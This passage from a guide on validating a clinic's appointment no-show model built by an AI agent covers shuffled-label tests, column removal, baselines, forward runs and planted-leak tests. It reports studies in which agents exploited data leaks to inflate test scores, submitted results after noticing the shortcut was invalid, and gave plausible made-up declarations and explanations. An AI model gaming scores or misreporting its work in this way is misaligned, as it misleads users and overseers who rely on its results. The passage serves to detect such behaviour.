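
```python
rng = np.random.default_rng(1)
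scores = []
for _ in range(20):
    fake = appointments.copy()
    fake["missed"] = rng.permutation(fake["missed"])
    scores.append(run_pipeline(fake))   # cleaning, splitting, search, scoring
print(np.mean(scores))                  # should be close to 0.5
```

The labels have to be shuffled before the first step of the pipeline. If the agent oversamples before splitting, for example, copies of the same row end up in both the training and test data with the same shuffled label, and the AUC rises well above 0.5. Choosing columns before the split has a similar effect. A scoring bug that gives every model a perfect log loss would also give one to a model trained on shuffled labels.

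Smaller leaks are harder to see. With 2,000 test rows, 400 of them missed appointments, the AUC of a pipeline without leaks will fall between about 0.47 and 0.53 in 95% of shuffles. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* reports that target encoding before the split raised AUC by 0.021 to 0.026 even for a column of random categories, and the noise in a single shuffle could easily hide a leak of that size. Averaging 20 shuffles reduces the noise to less than a quarter of that level. The leak is larger when categories are small, because a row's own label makes up about 1/c of the average for a category with c rows, which is nearly a third for the clinic's patient numbers.

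The test does not detect target leakage. Shuffling breaks the link between the follow-up column and the label, so a model that uses the column will score 0.5 and appear sound. The test also misses duplicate rows in the original spreadsheet, since each duplicate gets its own shuffled label. To find out whether the model benefits from recognising patients, the tester can move each patient's whole list of outcomes to another patient with the same number of appointments. A model trained and tested on the same patients will then still score above 0.5.

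Rerunning everything includes rerunning the search for the best model. On Depresjon, a dataset about depression, *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) compared shuffled runs of a fixed pipeline with shuffled runs that repeated the search each time. Repeating the search raised the average score by 0.044, a selection bias that a fixed pipeline would have hidden. The paper cautions that passing the test doesn't prove there is no leakage.

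Researchers also check whether a model has found anything at all by testing whether its real score is higher than its scores with shuffled labels. A model with the follow-up column would pass this test easily, so *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) goes too far in treating a clear difference as evidence of a true, generalisable relationship. *bioLeak* more cautiously calls its version "diagnostic rather than dispositive". The package can also compare shuffled labels with stored predictions instead of refitting the model. This is much faster, but the result will be close to 0.5 even if the pipeline leaks, so an agent that takes this shortcut hasn't tested the pipeline.

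The tester can rerun the agent as well as its script. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex answer a yes-or-no question about each of 11 datasets on a scale from 0 (no) to 100 (yes). For each dataset, they ran the agent 100 times on the real data and 100 times with every column shuffled, while also making small changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as renaming columns. They conclude that a "yes" was not well supported for six datasets. For five of those, the agent's average answer was "no", but a user who ran it once might get a "yes". For the sixth, the agent leaned towards "yes" (55.8), but its answers overlapped too much with those it gave on the shuffled data. The agent's reported confidence was a poor guide to how stable its conclusions were.

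### Removing the strongest column

To check for target leakage, the tester finds the column that contributes most to the predictions, removes it, refits the model and compares the scores. If the clinic's AUC falls from 0.99 to 0.70 without the follow-up column, somebody should ask when staff fill in that column.

The reverse test fits a model to one column at a time. *Provenance, Not Behaviour* (2026) does this for Edge-IIoTset, a dataset for detecting attacks on connected devices, and calculates the share of rows whose value in that column occurs with only one label. It also checks whether a column writes zero as "0" for one label and "0.0" for the other. A clinic's export could have the same fault if one program writes "none" for patients who came and another leaves a blank for those who didn't.

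A large drop in performance after removing a doubtful column doesn't prove a leak, because some legitimate columns are very informative. A leak can also remain after a small drop, because if two columns both reveal the outcome, the model can use the second when the first is gone. It is therefore better to remove all the doubtful columns together. The tester should also check measures other than AUC. In hospital records from the MIMIC database, Bao and colleagues found that late columns raised AUC by only 0.07 but raised AUPRC, which depends more on finding the rare cases, by 0.38.

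### Comparing the model with a simple rule

The holder of the sealed set should also score a simple rule, such as phoning everyone who missed their last appointment, on the same rows as the model. Using the same rows makes the comparison more precise, because only rows where one is right and the other wrong affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose 10% of rows are like this and the model is three points more accurate. With 683 independent cases, the 95% margin on the difference is about 2.4 points, so the advantage would be just distinguishable from zero. The comparison can stop the clinic from adopting a model that is no better than the simple rule, but it doesn't detect leakage.

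A model can also beat every rule on accuracy and still be less useful than phoning everyone. *Net benefit*, one of the measures that Bao and colleagues check, takes the cost of a wasted call into account:

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

A model's net benefit is TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t), where TP is the number of missed appointments it flags, FP is the number of kept appointments it flags, n is the total number of appointments, and t is the lowest risk at which a call is worth making. Suppose the model flags 400 of 1,000 appointments, including 160 of the 200 that patients will miss. If staff think a call is worthwhile at a risk of 10%, the model's net benefit is 0.133, compared with 0.111 for phoning everyone. If calls cost so little that a risk of 2% is enough, phoning everyone has a net benefit of 0.184, compared with 0.155 for the model, so the clinic doesn't need the model.

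### Running the model on new appointments

*Forward validation* means running the finished model on cases whose outcomes nobody knows yet. At a clinic, for example, the model predicts each day which patients will come to the next day's appointments. The clinic saves the predictions in a dated file, and staff work as usual without seeing them. Later, the manager compares the predictions with who came.

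A forward run is the best test for target leakage because the model gets the columns as they are when the prediction is needed. An old export shows every column in its final state, and even a careful data holder may not know which ones staff fill in late. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) suggests reconstructing and freezing what was visible at the time of prediction. A forward run does this automatically, as long as nobody fills in the file afterwards.

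If the clinic's 10,000 appointments cover two years, it has about 96 a week, so collecting 1,160 would take 12 weeks. Kapoor and Narayanan write that a limited trial like this is among the most common recommendations for detecting leakage in commercial models, where a rough idea of performance is often enough. They consider it unsuitable for scientific claims, but the clinic's needs are closer to the commercial case.

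The review of published guidance calls testing on later data from the same place a weak form of validation, because it doesn't show whether the model works elsewhere. That matters little if only this clinic will use the model. If the clinic belongs to a group, the holder could keep back a whole branch's data for testing. According to *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, the branch must have enough cases with the outcome, but holding back a very large branch can make the model worse.

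The table shows which tests would reveal which faults, assuming that the holder scores the model with separate code.

| Fault | Sealed set of old appointments | Shuffled labels | Strongest column removed | New appointments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses the follow-up column | Only if the holder blanks the column | No | Usually | Yes |
| The same patients are in training and test data, but the model is for new patients | Yes, if scored on new patients | Only if each patient's outcomes move together | No | Yes, if scored on new patients |
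| The agent chooses columns before splitting the rows | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The agent reports the best of 200 models | Yes | Only if the whole search runs again | No | Yes |
| The scoring code has a bug | Yes | Often | No | Yes |
| Earlier phone calls hide some patients' true risk | No | No | No | No |

To detect the last fault, staff would have to leave some patients uncalled at random and see how many of them come.

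### Planting a leak to test the agent

All of these tests concern one model. To find out whether an agent can be trusted with the next spreadsheet, a tester can plant a known leak and see what the agent does:

1. Start with a copy of the data that has no known leaks.
2. Add one fault, such as a column that staff could only have filled in after the appointment.
3. Give the agent the request that an ordinary user would write.
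4. Record whether the final model uses the column, and whether the agent tells the user about it.
5. Repeat this many times, and include some runs with nothing planted, so that an agent that throws away good columns doesn't look careful.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), the largest published test of this kind, gave seven agents invented tables with one of three faults. In the first, rows from the same source, such as a user or device, appeared in both the training data and the visible test data. In the second, the visible test rows had near-duplicates in the training data. In the third, the labels were coin flips, so the correct answer was that nothing could be predicted. The agents had to improve their score on the visible test data, and the researchers then scored the result on hidden rows without the fault.

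Two language models judged that the agents had exploited the fault in 57.1% of runs. The rate was 82.5% for shared sources, 72.5% for near-duplicates and 16.3% for coin flips. It was higher on small tables, at 70.7% for tables with 100 rows and 47.9% for those with 100,000. Explicitly warning the agents about leakage, duplicates and shared sources lowered the overall rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Asking them to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference.

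In half of these runs, nobody had told the agent that the model was for new users or devices. Looking up past values would be reasonable if the model were for existing ones. The runs with the warning are harder to excuse. In most of the runs where an agent exploited a fault, it had also recognised the shortcut, according to its log. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the shortcut's validity in 34.7% of such runs but submitted the result anyway.

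Bao and colleagues' September tests had better results, with no leaks once the agents were given the prediction time. Telling an agent a fact about how the model will be used may help more than a general warning, but the two studies can't be compared directly because they used different language models and different faults. Ten clean runs per agent are also weak evidence, since even 30 would be consistent with a leakage rate of about 12%.

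The names of planted columns also matter. When Bao and colleagues gave late columns meaningless or misleading names, a small open model used them in all five usable runs, up from three of five with the original names. A checker that looked for suspicious names went from finding every leak to finding none. A realistic test should therefore include columns called `status_2` as well as `follow_up_call`. The planted fault should also look natural. *Talking Trees* (2025), which corrupted data to check whether an agent was relying on a memorised benchmark, warns that an agent may notice something odd and change its behaviour.

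### Forms and checklists

Documentation can make someone state what the other tests need to check, though it can't measure a model's accuracy. Kapoor and Narayanan's *model info sheet*, a 21-question form, requires three arguments: that the test data stayed separate, that every feature is legitimate, and that the test cases represent the cases the claim is about. They applied the sheet to the four faulty civil war papers and concluded that it would have revealed every leak. But they already knew what the leaks were, so this doesn't show that the original researchers would have found them.

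*REFORMS* is a broader, 32-item checklist that 19 researchers from several fields agreed on. It also covers mistakes of interpretation, such as claiming that a model is ready for clinical use when nobody has tested it outside the original conditions. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* cites evidence from other fields that reporting standards improve research, but calls a checklist "far from enough".

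TRIPOD+AI lists what a study of a clinical prediction model should report, and PROBAST+AI helps reviewers judge the study's risk of bias. Bao and colleagues turned some of the principles behind them into automatic checks, but they chose the numerical thresholds themselves, and independent experts haven't yet assessed the checks.

None of this work compares error rates with and without a form. The closest thing to a trial with non-experts is a small demonstration of *PRAISE* (Achterweust, Groot Nibbelink and colleagues, 2026), a step-by-step workflow that includes a leakage checklist. Three chemistry students and their tutor, none of whom had programmed before, used it to reproduce and extend a published model of how enzymes interact with other molecules. They could compare their results with published ones, which the clinic manager wouldn't have, and no group worked without the checklist.

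A more serious objection is that an agent can fill in any form convincingly. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes giving Claude a dataset of pure noise and getting a plausible explanation for every spurious finding. Bao and colleagues' automatic checker rejects a calculated column if the agent doesn't declare which columns it came from, but it accepts a made-up declaration. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that wrong answers on an info sheet could give reviewers false assurance.

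A form is therefore most useful when somebody else can check the answers. "No patient number appears in both the training and test files" is a better answer than "The test set is independent" because the manager can check it in a spreadsheet. The manager should also personally answer the questions about columns.

### A procedure for the clinic

The manager could combine these checks as follows. Steps marked with an asterisk need an outside expert, such as a statistician or data scientist who had no part in building the model.

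1. Write down what counts as a missed appointment, when staff need the prediction, and whether the model is for new patients, returning patients or both. Choose a simple rule that the model has to beat, and by how much.
2. List when staff fill in each column, and delete those they complete after the prediction is due.
3. Have the person who runs the booking system keep back the latest 2,000 appointments. Give the agent the rest, along with the notes from steps 1 and 2.
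4. Ask the agent to save its code, its full log and the number of models it tried.
5. \* Rerun the whole pipeline 20 times with shuffled labels, then once without the strongest column. Send any fault back to the agent before anyone opens the sealed set.
6. \* Freeze the model and score it once on the sealed appointments, alongside the simple rule. Report the margin of error, allowing for repeat patients.
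7. Run the model for 12 weeks without showing staff the predictions, and count how often it and the simple rule were right.
8. \* If staff have phoned some patients in the past, work out whether the model predicts the risk without a call. This may require leaving a random group uncalled.

A clinic that can't find an expert should still do steps 1, 2 and 7. The manager can do the counting for step 7 in a spreadsheet, and the result doesn't depend on anything the agent reported. Without step 8, though, the manager shouldn't use the model to decide to stop calling patients whom staff have always phoned.
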